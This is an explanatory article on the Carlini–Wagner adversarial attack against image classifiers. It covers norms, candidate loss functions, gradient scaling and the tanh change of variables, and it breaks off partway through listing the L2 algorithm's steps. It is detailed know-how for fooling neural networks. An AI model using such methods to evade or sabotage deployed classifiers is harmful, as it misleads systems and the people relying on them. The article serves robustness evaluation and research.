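# The Carlini–Wagner Attack: How It Works and How It Broke Defences

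## The problem the attack solves, and earlier ways of solving it

The Carlini–Wagner attack is a method for fooling image classifiers. Given an image and a wrong label the attacker has chosen, it searches for a very small change to the pixels that makes a neural network assign that label. It minimises the sum of two terms, the size of the change and a penalty that falls as the network comes closer to assigning the wrong label. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, of the University of California, Berkeley, published the attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), with versions for three measures of size. They meant it as a test for defences, because they thought existing attacks were too weak to show whether a defence worked.

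### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier takes an image x and returns one label out of a fixed set. The image enters as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one per pixel in greyscale and three per pixel in colour. A picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 pixels and so becomes a list of 784 numbers. The layers of the network turn that list into one score per class. These scores are the logits, written Z(x). A final step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities F(x) by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

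F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ)

For instance, logits of 4, 2 and 1 become probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The label C(x) is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit because the softmax never changes the order of the scores.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for an input close to a natural one that the model classifies wrongly. Szegedy and colleagues found such inputs for every network they studied and every image they tried, usually with changes that a person could hardly see. Random noise strong enough to make MNIST digits barely readable (a standard deviation of 1 per pixel) still left half of the images correctly classified, while computed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought accuracy to zero. So adversarial examples lie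 close to nearly every image, but one has to search for them. Many of them also fooled other networks that had been trained separately, an effect called transfer.

In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class t and must make the classifier output it. An untargeted attack is easier because any wrong class will do. Carlini and Wagner considered only targeted attacks, reasoning that an untargeted attack is a faster but often less accurate alternative to targeting every wrong class in turn and keeping the closest result. The difficulty of a targeted attack depends a lot on the target (a 4 is closer to a 9 than to a 0), so they report results for three cases. The average case targets a wrong class chosen at random. For the other two, they attack every wrong class and keep the easiest (best case) or the hardest (worst case). On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they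 tried only 100 random targets per image to save time, so the best and worst cases there are approximations. If a classifier is right on only 80% of images, the best-case change is zero for the other 20%, because those are already misclassified.

Carlini and Wagner also assume white-box access: the attacker knows the network's architecture and all its parameters, and can therefore compute gradients through it. They justify this by arguing that an attacker who can only query a network can train a substitute, attack the substitute, and rely on the resulting adversarial examples to transfer to the original network.

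### Measuring the size of a change

An attack that looks for a small change needs a definition of small. The usual ones are the Lp norms. For a change δ with components δ₁ to δₙ,

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 gives the sum of the absolute changes, and p = 2 gives ordinary Euclidean length. As p grows without limit the formula tends to the largest single change, which is the L-infinity norm. L0 does not come out of the formula and is not strictly a norm; it is a count of the pixels that differ. (In a colour image Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three channels differs.)

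The table compares two changes. The first, δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0), applies to a four-pixel image. The second moves all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.02 each.

| Norm | What it measures | δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | 784 pixels, 0.02 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of pixels changed | 2 | 784 |
| L1 | sum of absolute changes | 0.7 | 15.68 |
| L2 | Euclidean length | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| L-infinity | largest single change | 0.4 | 0.02 |

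The two changes are about equally large under L2, but the first is far smaller under L0 and twenty times larger under L-infinity. An attack built for one norm can therefore look poor under another, and a claim that a network resists "small" changes means little without a stated norm. Carlini and Wagner used L0, L2 and L-infinity because earlier work had used them. They declined to say which was best, and thought that none of them matched human judgement of similarity perfectly.

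### The constrained problem and the first penalty method

With a norm chosen, the attacker's task becomes an optimisation problem. The image x and the target t stay fixed, and the unknown is δ:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ
subject to C(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0,1]ⁿ

The second condition, a "box constraint", keeps every pixel within the legal range, so that the result is still an image. This condition is manageable, and the first is the main obstacle. C returns a label, so a small change to a pixel almost always leaves its output the same, and when the output does change, it jumps to a different label. Gradient methods work by following slopes, and C has almost no slope to follow.

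Szegedy and colleagues got round this by dropping the condition and adding a penalty in its place. Their penalty is the loss that the network would incur if the target were the correct answer, typically the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the target's probability. It falls smoothly as the target becomes more likely. They solved

minimise c·‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t)
subject to x + δ ∈ [0,1]ⁿ

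with box-constrained L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates the curvature of a function from its recent gradients and can respect upper and lower limits on each variable. An outer search then tries different values of c. For a convex loss this procedure would find the exact answer. Neural networks are not convex, so it finds an approximation, and nothing guarantees how good a one.

The constant c is a common source of confusion, because Carlini and Wagner attach it to the other term. They minimise

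‖δ‖ₚ + c·f(x + δ)

where f plays the part of the loss. If both methods used the same distance and the same loss, the two forms would be the same problem: divide the first by its c and the second appears, with 1/c as the new constant. But the constants run in opposite directions. In the 2013 form a large c makes distance expensive, so the closest adversarial example comes from the largest c at which the attack still succeeds. (The text of the 2013 paper has "minimum c" here, presumably a slip.) In Carlini and Wagner's form a large c puts the weight on misclassification, and one wants the smallest c that succeeds. They also changed the loss itself, from cross-entropy to a function of the logits, and that turned out to matter much more than the place of the constant.

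### Faster and sparser attacks

L-BFGS was slow, and between 2014 and 2016 other researchers published several alternatives. Each either gave something up for speed or was designed for a different norm.

Fast gradient sign, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, serves the L-infinity norm and needs a single gradient. It moves every pixel by the same amount ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient:

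x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here J is the training loss and y the correct label, so the step makes the correct answer less likely. A targeted version instead takes a step to reduce the loss for t. The method is based on the idea that networks behave almost linearly near an image. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, a change of ε per input shifts the output by εmn, which is large when n is large even though no pixel changes by more than ε. With ε = 0.25, the method gave a maxout network an error rate of 89.4% on MNIST. That is high for a method that takes so little computation, but the change applied to every pixel was a quarter of the full range from black to white.

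Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated the step many times at a smaller size. Their attack starts from the original image and clips the result after each step so that no pixel differs from its original value by more than ε. Carlini and Wagner's summary gives a different formula, which starts at zero and clips the step instead. On an ImageNet network, the iterated attack did better than the single step for ε below 48 on the 0–255 pixel scale, and its changes were much finer. In both attacks, the attacker sets ε in advance and looks for any misclassification within that limit, rather than for the smallest change that causes one. Kurakin and colleagues point out that neither attack guarantees a misclassification.

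The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) is designed for the L0 norm, so it changes few pixels, but by a lot. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, compute the derivative of every class output with respect to every pixel, then score each pair of pixels by how much changing both would raise the target class's output and lower the rest. The attack changes the best pair and recomputes the scores, repeating until the label changes or it reaches a limit on the number of pixels. They used pairs because very few single pixels both raise the target output and lower all the others, but one pixel in a pair can compensate where the other falls short. On MNIST, the attack reached its target 97.10% of the time and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 of 784.

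*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced an untargeted attack built mainly for the L2 norm. The attack treats the network as linear around the current point, which makes the boundaries between classes flat and gives an exact formula for the shortest step across the nearest one. Because the real boundaries are curved, that step may not change the label, so the algorithm repeats the calculation from each new point until the label changes. Like L-BFGS, DeepFool is a minimum-norm attack, meaning that it looks for the smallest successful change, but its search is greedy and may not find it.

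Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also compared three of these methods. On one network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, DeepFool's changes averaged 2.3% of the image's L2 length, against 2.4% for L-BFGS and 12% for fast gradient sign. DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image, L-BFGS more than 50, and fast gradient sign 0.18. The comparison slightly disadvantages fast gradient sign, which is designed to keep the L-infinity norm small, not L2. Still, its changes were about five times as large as DeepFool's, so anyone who had tested that network with fast gradient sign alone would have thought it much more robust than it was. The DeepFool paper warns that imprecise attacks can lead to such misleading conclusions about robustness.

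### A defence that stopped the attacks of its day

The warning soon applied to defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). The method trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first. It appeared to work very well. The success rate of the attack used to test it fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, which Carlini and Wagner round to "from 95% to 0.5%", and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on ordinary images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

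All of these figures come from one attack, JSMA, run on 100 images with nine targets each and at most 112 changed pixels. Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that the defended network might still be vulnerable to L-BFGS, fast gradient sign or other methods, but thought distillation would probably help against those too. A later note, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016), reported that it did help against fast gradient sign. Papernot and colleagues also argued that an attacker who knew of the defence would have no clear way to use that knowledge.

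A network's robustness on one image can be defined as the size of the smallest change that fools it. Nobody knows this size directly, but a successful attack gives an upper bound. If an attack finds a change of L2 size 1.4 that works, the smallest such change is at most 1.4, and a better attack may later lower the bound to 0.9. A failed attack gives no bound, because either no small change exists or the search missed it, and the failure doesn't show which. Showing that a network is robust requires a lower bound, which is a proof that no change below a certain size can work. Carlini and Wagner note that such proofs are much harder to obtain, and that every attempt up to then had relied on approximations.

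Papernot and colleagues reported that the average share of pixels an attacker had to change on MNIST rose from 1.55% to 13.79% after distillation, and they called this an increase in robustness. But both numbers came from JSMA and are only upper bounds. They could have risen because the network became more robust or because JSMA became worse at finding small changes. Carlini and Wagner already had some reason to suspect the second explanation. In a short 2016 paper, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, they had slightly modified a standard attack and reached the chosen target on 96.4% of MNIST images despite the defence. To build a stronger attack that was not a modification of an existing one, they returned to the 2013 penalty problem and tried different functions in place of its loss.

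## The objective function: seven candidates and why the logit margin won

Carlini and Wagner dealt with the condition C(x + δ) = t by replacing it with a function f that changes gradually as the pixels change. The revised version of *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) states what f has to satisfy:

C(x + δ) = t if and only if f(x + δ) ≤ 0

If f ≤ 0 guarantees the label t, a search that pushes f down to zero has succeeded. If the label t guarantees f ≤ 0, the search can stop as soon as the label changes to t. All functions that meet both conditions describe the same set of adversarial examples, so in principle they are interchangeable. In practice they perform differently, because gradient descent follows the slope of f, and the slopes differ greatly.

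### The seven functions

Carlini and Wagner tried seven functions. In the table, Fₜ and Zₜ are the target's probability and logit, and Fₘ and Zₘ are the highest probability and logit among the other classes. The notation (e)⁺ means max(e, 0), and softplus(e) means log(1 + exp(e)), a smooth curve close to (e)⁺ except around zero.

| Function | Formula in the revised paper | Computed from |
|---|---|---|
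| f1 | −loss(x′, t) + 1 | probabilities |
| f2 | (Fₘ − Fₜ)⁺ | probabilities |
| f3 | softplus(Fₘ − Fₜ) − log 2 | probabilities |
| f4 | (0.5 − Fₜ)⁺ | probabilities |
| f5 | −log(2Fₜ − 2) | probabilities |
| f6 | (Zₘ − Zₜ)⁺ | logits |
| f7 | softplus(Zₘ − Zₜ) − log 2 | logits |

f1 is based on the cross-entropy loss for the target, the penalty that Szegedy and colleagues had suggested in 2013. f2 measures how far the target's probability is behind that of the leading class. It stops at zero, so once the target leads, a longer lead brings no further reduction. A function with a corner like this is called a hinge. f3 rounds off the corner with softplus, and it subtracts log 2 because softplus(0) = log 2.

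f4 compares the target with a fixed threshold instead of with the other classes, since a class that holds more than half of the total probability must be the top class. f5 applies a logarithm to the same comparison. f6 and f7 have the same form as f2 and f3, with logits in place of probabilities.

The hinge has a theoretical advantage. In the first version of their paper, Carlini and Wagner note that for f2, f4 and f6, the best solution of the original constrained problem is also the best solution of the penalty problem as c grows without limit. Once an image has the target's label, f is 0 and can't go lower, so the algorithm only has to reduce the distance to the original image. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, gives this as the benefit of the logit version over cross-entropy.

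### Two misprints, and what the functions probably were

Two of the formulas can't be right as written. Cross-entropy is −log Fₜ, where Fₜ is the probability the network assigns to the target class t. That makes f1 equal to log Fₜ + 1, which falls as the target becomes less likely, so minimising it would move the image away from t. In f5, Fₜ is never more than 1, so 2Fₜ − 2 is never positive and has no real logarithm.

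The paper's first version suggests how this happened. Carlini and Wagner had originally set up the comparison as an untargeted problem, with s standing for the correct class. There f1 was −loss(x′, s) + 1 and f5 was −log(2 − 2Fₛ), and both formulas make sense, because both go down as the correct class loses probability. The revised version seems to have put t in the place of s without turning the signs round. (It still explains the symbol s underneath the list, though none of the seven formulas contains it any more.) The following corrections are a reconstruction and do not appear in the paper:

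f1 = loss(x′, t) − 1 = −log Fₜ − 1
f5 = −log(2Fₜ) = −log Fₜ − log 2

Even with these corrections, three of the seven functions fail the stated condition. A target with probability 0.45 wins against classes with 0.30 and 0.25, but f4 is then 0.05 and f5 is 0.105, both above zero. The corrected f1 reaches zero when Fₜ is 1/e, about 0.37, but a target can win with a lower probability or lose with a higher one. The other four functions meet the condition, leaving exact ties aside. These flaws have a limited effect because adding a constant to f leaves its gradient unchanged, so they only affect the point at which f indicates success.

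Carlini later turned the list into a test for language models, *find bug in paper*, in which a model has to name the equations that violate the condition. His answer key lists f1, f3, f4, f5 and f7 but gives no reasons. The algebra confirms that f1, f4 and f5 violate the condition. The key appears to be wrong about f3 and f7, since softplus(e) is at most log 2 exactly when e is at most 0.

### The comparison on MNIST

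Carlini and Wagner tested each function on 1,000 random instances from MNIST. Each attack used 20 steps of binary search over c, with 10,000 iterations of Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts its step size to each variable, for each value of c. In 92% of cases, Adam was within 5% of its optimum after 1,000 iterations, so too few iterations are an unlikely reason for the failures. Carlini and Wagner report the same ranking on CIFAR but published only the MNIST figures.

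The table gives the mean L2 distortion, with the success rate in parentheses, for the version that uses a tanh substitution to keep pixels in the legal range.

| Function | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 (cross-entropy) | 2.46 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| f2 (hinge on probabilities) | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| f3 (soft hinge on probabilities) | 4.54 (77%) | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
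| f4 (probability against one half) | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| f5 (logarithm of the probability) | 1.97 (100%) | 3.58 (100%) | 6.42 (100%) |
| f6 (hinge on logits) | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| f7 (soft hinge on logits) | 1.96 (100%) | 3.53 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) |

Distortions can be compared fairly only among the four functions that always succeeded, because the means cover successful attacks only. In the average case, f2 has the lowest mean, 3.22 against 3.47 for f6, but it failed on more than half of the instances. Its mean falls from 4.55 for the easiest target to 2.93 for the hardest, although harder targets can't need smaller changes. This happens because the difficult instances drop out of the mean, until only the easiest 18% remain.

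Among those four, f6 comes first, then f7 and f5 close behind, with f1 clearly last. In the average case f1 needs changes 25% larger than f6 does. The lead of f6 over f5 is only 3% there and 6% in the worst case. The revised paper gives no standard deviations, so it's hard to judge gaps as small as these, but f6 has the lowest mean of the four in eight of the nine combinations of case and pixel encoding. (In the ninth, it loses by 0.01.)

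The accompanying text calls cross-entropy (f1) the worst of the seven functions and gives a factor of three between best and worst, which doesn't quite match the results. Cross-entropy is the worst of the functions that always succeed, but an attacker would surely prefer it to f2, f3 or f4, which fail about half the time in the average case. The sentence about cross-entropy is left over from the paper's first version, which it fitted better because f1 had the highest mean distortion of the seven there, at 2.03, compared with 1.11 for f6.

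### Why the scale of the gradient matters

Carlini and Wagner explain the differences by the constant c. The attack minimises distance plus c·f, with c fixed for an entire run of gradient descent. This works only if the gradients of c·f and the distance term stay roughly balanced from the original image to the adversarial one. If the gradient of f is tiny at the start and large later, no single value of c suits both stages.

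At the start, moving the image by a small amount ε adds ε to the distance. The move pays only if c·f goes down by more than ε, and so

c > 1 / |∇f(x)|

A tiny gradient at the original image therefore requires a huge c. (The inequality assumes the plain norm. The finished L2 attack uses the squared norm, which is flat at the starting point, so any positive c moves the image a little, but moving it far still takes a large c.) Because c is still huge when the gradient later becomes large, the loss term overwhelms the distance term, and the optimiser moves in whatever direction lowers f fastest, regardless of how much distance this adds. Carlini and Wagner call this "overly-greedy".

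Losses based on probabilities have such a gradient because of the softmax. To show this, Carlini and Wagner took the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR, made an adversarial example from each, and followed the straight line from the image to its adversarial example. The target's logit rose almost linearly along the line, with a correlation above 0.9. If the logit rises linearly, the probability follows an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat at first, then grows exponentially, and is steep near the boundary between the classes. A correlation above 0.9 allows a fair amount of curvature, but the S shape needs only a roughly steady rise. Gradient descent also doesn't have to follow the straight line.

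Carlini and Wagner found that the average gradient grew by a factor of about 500,000, from about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image to 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. By the inequality, a gradient of 2⁻²⁰ requires a c above roughly one million. When they searched for c between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10¹⁰ using f4, the average value they found was 10⁶, close to that bound.

### A three-class example

A three-class example shows the effect. Suppose an image starts with logits of 12 for its original class, −2 for the target and 3 for a third class. The attack moves the image along a line where the original class's logit falls as fast as the target's rises, and the third stays constant. For f1, f4 and f6, the table gives the loss and, in parentheses, its slope, which is how much the loss falls along this line for each unit increase in the target's logit minus the original class's. Here f1 is the cross-entropy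 with the correct sign and without its constant.

| Logits (original, target, third) | Fₜ | f1 | f4 | f6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, −2, 3 | 0.00000083 | 14.00 (1.00) | 0.500 (0.00000083) | 14 (1) |
| 8.5, 1.5, 3 | 0.00091 | 7.00 (0.997) | 0.499 (0.00090) | 7 (1) |
| 5.5, 4.5, 3 | 0.254 | 1.37 (0.718) | 0.246 (0.182) | 1 (1) |
| 4.5, 5.5, 3 | 0.690 | 0.37 (0.282) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| 2, 8, 3 | 0.991 | 0.009 (0.006) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

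Suppose the distance increases by one unit for each unit the target gains on the original class. The attack then keeps moving only where c times the slope is greater than 1.

f6 has a slope of 1 up to the boundary and 0 beyond it, so any c above 1 moves the image to the point where the two leading classes tie, and no further.

With f4, the first step needs a c of about 1.2 million. By the third row, the slope has grown by a factor of about 220,000, so the loss term's gradient is now 220,000 times as large as the distance term's. This does no harm on a single line, because the search can go only one way. But a real image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, and the distance term, which should guide the search towards the smallest combination of pixel changes, has practically no influence at this point.

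f1 has neither of these patterns. Its slope is 1 at the start, the same as for f6, and declines slowly to 0.5 at the tie. A c slightly above 2 is just enough to change the label. If c is 4, the attack continues until the target's probability is 0.72, and with c at 100 it continues to 0.985. The image has already changed class and all of the additional distance is waste.

### Whether the explanation fits cross-entropy

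The example disagrees with the paper on one point. Carlini and Wagner present their argument for f4 and add that the argument for f1 is similar. They also write that the gradient of f1 is the same as that of Fₜ, and hence tiny near the original image. That is true of f4, apart from the sign, but not of cross-entropy for the target. The logarithm undoes the flattening effect of the softmax:

loss(x, t) = −log Fₜ = −Zₜ + log Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ)

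The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit Zᵢ is Fᵢ for every class other than the target and Fₜ − 1 for the target. When the target's probability is close to zero, the target's derivative is close to −1, its largest possible magnitude. The corresponding derivative of f4 is −Fₜ(1 − Fₜ), which is close to zero in the same case. The derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels are the same for every loss, so backpropagating to the pixels doesn't remove this difference.

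Cross-entropy for the target also flattens out after the attack succeeds. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023), a paper on targeted attacks that transfer between models, found that under cross-entropy the target's lead over the other classes grew quickly and then levelled off. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) explains that when the target's lead m is large enough, adding exp(−m) to 1 gives exactly 1 in computer arithmetic. The target's entry in the gradient then rounds to exactly zero, though the entries for the other classes do not. In 32-bit arithmetic this happens at a lead of about 16.6.

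Rounding probably did not also spoil the probability losses at the start on this network. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that a 32-bit exponential becomes zero at an exponent of about −103. A gradient of 2⁻²⁰ corresponds to a target that trails by roughly 14 logits, which is far short of that limit, so the computer could still represent these small numbers.

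The remaining objection to f1 is that it keeps falling after the label has changed. The search over c should have limited the harm from this. In the three-class example, a c slightly above 2 adds almost no unnecessary distance, and 20 steps of binary search can find such a value quite precisely. So it isn't obvious why f1 needed changes 25% larger than f6 did.

The results for f5 are also puzzling. With the signs corrected, f1 and f5 differ only by a constant, so they have the same gradient everywhere. The optimiser should have produced the same images with both, yet the average distortion was 4.35 for f1 and 3.58 for f5. The difference in constants doesn't explain the gap, because f1 has the more lenient threshold and should have done better, if anything. So at least one of the two functions in the experiment was very probably not the one reconstructed here.

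The untargeted f1 from the first version of the paper would fit both the poor results and the explanation. It is log Fₛ + 1, where s is the correct class, and its slope with respect to that class's logit is 1 − Fₛ. On the path in the example, this slope is 0.00012 at the start, 0.31 just before the boundary, 0.75 just after it and almost 1 at the end. So f1 has both faults, because its slope is very small when the attack begins and keeps growing after the attack succeeds.

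In the first version of their paper, Carlini and Wagner blamed the second fault, pointing out that this loss has no lower bound, so gradient descent finds "very strong, but very distant, adversarial examples". The untargeted f5 has a slope of Fₛ, which is nearly 1 at the start and shrinks once the attack succeeds. It tied with f6 at 1.11 in the first version's results. Neither version establishes which function produced the 4.35 in the revised results. If f5 was the correctly signed cross-entropy, cross-entropy came within 3% of the winner in the average case, and its poor reputation in targeted attacks on ordinary networks is largely undeserved.

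For untargeted attacks, there is better evidence against cross-entropy loss. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) shows that the gradient of this loss approaches zero when the correct class has a probability near 1, and that a computer may round it to exactly zero. The paper also tested projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and returns to the permitted distance after each one, on a CIFAR-10 network with its logits divided by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The measured robustness changed, even though dividing all logits by the same number never changes a label and so leaves the network's true robustness the same.

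*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports a similar contrast on one defence. With changes limited to 0.1, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and more than 32% of the time with a loss based on logits. The cross-entropy gradient varied in size by several orders of magnitude, while the gradient of the logit loss varied by no more than about one. This supports the argument that a loss should keep its scale, but because the test used a fixed-budget attack on a defended network, it is weak evidence about distortion on an ordinary MNIST classifier.

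Neither version of the paper explains why f2 and f3 failed even more often than f4, but the three-class example suggests a possible reason. At the starting point, the leader's probability is nearly 1, and the quickest way to lower Fₘ − Fₜ is to take probability away from the leader. Raising the third class's logit lowers f2 about 74 times as fast as raising the target's, because the third class's logit is higher to begin with. A targeted attack that follows this gradient first moves toward the third class, which doesn't count as a success, and it may get stuck there. This would also fit the drop from 80% success on the easiest target to 18% on the hardest, since the easiest target is often the class already in second place.

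### The loss in the finished attack

Carlini and Wagner chose f6 and modified it slightly. The result is the logit-margin loss:

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

The inner maximum is the largest logit among the other classes, and subtracting the target's logit from it gives a value that is positive while the target is behind. The outer maximum stops the loss from falling below −κ, where κ is the margin by which the attacker requires the target to lead. With κ = 0, the setting in most of the paper's experiments, the formula is exactly f6. In the example, the loss starts at 14, falls by one for each unit that the target gains on the original class, and reaches zero when their logits are equal. If the distance term then pulls the image back across the boundary, the loss becomes positive again and pushes the image towards the target class, so the search settles close to the boundary.

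The margin loss is still sensitive to the scale of the logits. Its slope of 1 is measured in logit units, so a network whose logits are all 1,000 times larger has a gradient 1,000 times larger. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness* notes that extreme rescaling could in principle hide the gradient of this loss too. In the Carlini–Wagner attack, the search over c can compensate for a change of scale. Attacks without such a search need another remedy, and later versions of the margin loss divide by a measure of the logits' spread.

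The other weakness is the inner maximum. The loss depends on just two logits at a time, and when a different class becomes the strongest rival, the gradient jumps. *MMA Training* (2018), which presents a method for training robust networks, found the gradients of the logit margin unstable for this reason. It replaces the maximum with a smooth one that takes all the other classes into account, and shows that the gradient of this soft margin is proportional to that of cross-entropy. For a target t the factor is 1 − Fₜ:

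∇ cross-entropy = (1 − Fₜ) · ∇ soft margin

At the start of a targeted attack the factor is practically 1, which also explains why the two losses behave so similarly there. The instability in *MMA Training* arose while the network's weights were changing, whereas an attacker works with fixed weights. Carlini and Wagner's comparison doesn't fully settle whether a smooth maximum would help an attack, because f7 smooths only the corner at zero and keeps the hard maximum over classes. The closest test is f5, if it was cross-entropy, and it did slightly worse than f6.

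## The L2 attack step by step: valid pixels, the constant c and the search

The logit-margin loss pushes the image towards misclassification. The attack must also keep every pixel between 0 and 1, which Carlini and Wagner ensured with a change of variables. The right value for the trade-off constant c varies from image to image, so they found it by repeated trial.

### Three ways to keep pixels in range

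The 2013 attack used the L-BFGS optimiser, which accepts upper and lower limits on each variable. Carlini and Wagner wanted to use Adam because it found equally good solutions much faster than gradient descent, with or without momentum. Neither Adam nor ordinary gradient descent accepts such limits, so Carlini and Wagner compared three other ways to impose them.

Projected gradient descent takes an ordinary step and then moves any pixel outside the valid range back to the nearest limit. This works well with plain gradient descent, but Adam and momentum methods move along a running average of recent gradients, which clipping does not change. For example, if a pixel is at 0.98 and the average pushes it up by 0.05 per step, clipping holds it at 1. If the gradient then reverses, the pixel stays at 1 for the several steps the average takes to change sign.

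Clipped gradient descent leaves the variables free and does the clipping inside the loss, which becomes f(min(max(x + δ, 0), 1)). The running average now matches the variables, but the loss has flat areas. If a pixel's variable has risen to 1.3, the network receives 1, and would still receive 1 if the variable fell to 1.2. The derivative of f for this pixel is therefore zero, so it gives the optimiser no direction towards a better value such as 0.8. Carlini and Wagner warn that the search can get stuck in such places. In their printed formula, however, the distance term still contains the unclipped δ and would pull the pixel back towards its original value, so the search may be less likely to get stuck than they suggest.

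The change of variables needs no clipping. It gives each pixel a new variable w and sets

x′ = (tanh(w) + 1)/2

The hyperbolic tangent rises from −1 to 1, so x′ lies between 0 and 1 for every w. The optimiser can therefore change w freely. Carlini and Wagner describe this as a smoothed form of clipping, because the curve flattens towards the limits but never becomes completely flat.

The flattening does slow some pixels down. The derivative of tanh(w) is 1 − tanh²(w), and therefore

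dx′/dw = (1 − tanh²(w))/2

Substituting tanh(w) = 2x′ − 1 gives the slope in terms of the pixel's own value:

dx′/dw = 2x′(1 − x′)

| Pixel value x′ | w | dx′/dw |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.999 | 3.45 | 0.002 |

In plain gradient descent, this slope shrinks both the gradient for w and the change in the pixel that a given step in w produces. A pixel at 0.999 therefore moves about 63,000 times more slowly than one at 0.5, if the loss is equally sensitive to both. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, which roughly cancels the shrinking of the gradient, so the pixel at 0.999 moves only about 250 times more slowly.

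At exactly 0 or 1, the slope is zero and w is infinite, so the attack has to shrink the image slightly before converting it. The released code for the L2 attack, *l2_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016), stores pixels on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5 and multiplies them by 1.999999 instead of the exact 2. The library of attacks and defences documented in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) also multiplies by a constant before the conversion and divides by it at the end.

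With the factor in Carlini's file, a pure black pixel, like most of those in an MNIST image, starts at w = −7.6, where the slope is 0.0000005. If Adam moves w by its learning rate of 0.01 at each step, raising this pixel to 0.1 takes about 650 steps, while raising a mid-grey pixel from 0.5 to 0.6 takes 20. Adam's steps can exceed the learning rate while gradients are growing, so the real number for the black pixel is probably lower.

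### How much the substitution matters

Carlini and Wagner tested all three methods on MNIST. With f6, the hinge on logits, every combination succeeded every time, and the mean distortions were as follows:

| Method | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of variables (tanh) | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 |
| Clipped gradient descent | 2.18 | 4.11 | 7.50 |
| Projected gradient descent | 1.95 | 3.41 | 5.89 |

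Projected descent did slightly better than tanh in the average and worst cases and was 0.01 worse in the best case. These runs used Adam, whose running averages conflict with clipping, but the conflict did no visible harm. Clipping inside the loss was clearly worse, by 18% in the average case and 24% in the worst. The tanh substitution was therefore a convenience, and the attack's strength does not depend on it.

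A second comparison agrees. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, built an attack that adds an L1 penalty to the L2 objective. When the penalty is zero, their optimiser is projected gradient descent with a form of momentum. It found changes with a mean L2 size of 1.953 for random targets on MNIST, against 1.972 for tanh with Adam. (With the L1 penalty switched on, tanh no longer works well.)

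The choice of method made more difference for the weaker losses. With f2, the hinge on probabilities, projected descent raised the average-case success rate from 44% under tanh to 74%, but it also raised the mean distortion of the successful attacks from 3.22 to 15.06.

Carlini and Wagner label these figures as L2 distortion, but they are probably squared distances. For the finished attack on MNIST, they report means of 1.36, 1.76 and 2.60 in the three cases, whose squares (1.85, 3.10 and 6.76) are much closer to the tanh results in the table. Under projected descent, f3 has a worst-case mean of 24.01. No L2 distance on MNIST can exceed 28, so as a plain distance this would mean turning most of the image from black to white or from white to black. In Carlini's file, the variable l2dist also holds a sum of squares with no root taken.

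The match isn't perfect, because a mean of squares can't be smaller than the square of the mean, and 6.03 is smaller than 6.76. The two experiments used different samples of images, which may explain the discrepancy. If the figures are squares, the ranking of methods and losses hardly changes, but the percentage gaps shrink by about half. Clipping would then increase distortion by about 9% in the average case, and f1's distortion would be about 12% larger than f6's instead of 25%.

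### The full objective and the algorithm

With the change of variables in place, the L2 attack looks for the w that solves

minimise ‖½(tanh(w) + 1) − x‖₂² + c·f(½(tanh(w) + 1))

where f is the logit-margin loss.

The optimization problem now has no constraints. The distance is squared because the plain norm has a sharp point at zero, where the search starts, and its gradient is undefined there. The squared norm is smooth, with gradient 2δ, so the pull back to the original image starts at zero and grows with the distance.

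The complete procedure has nine steps:

1. Shrink the image slightly and convert it to w. Set c to 0.001, with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 10¹⁰ for later values of c.
2. Start gradient descent at the original image, with Adam's running averages reset.
3. At each iteration, turn w into an image, compute the logits and the objective, and let Adam update w.
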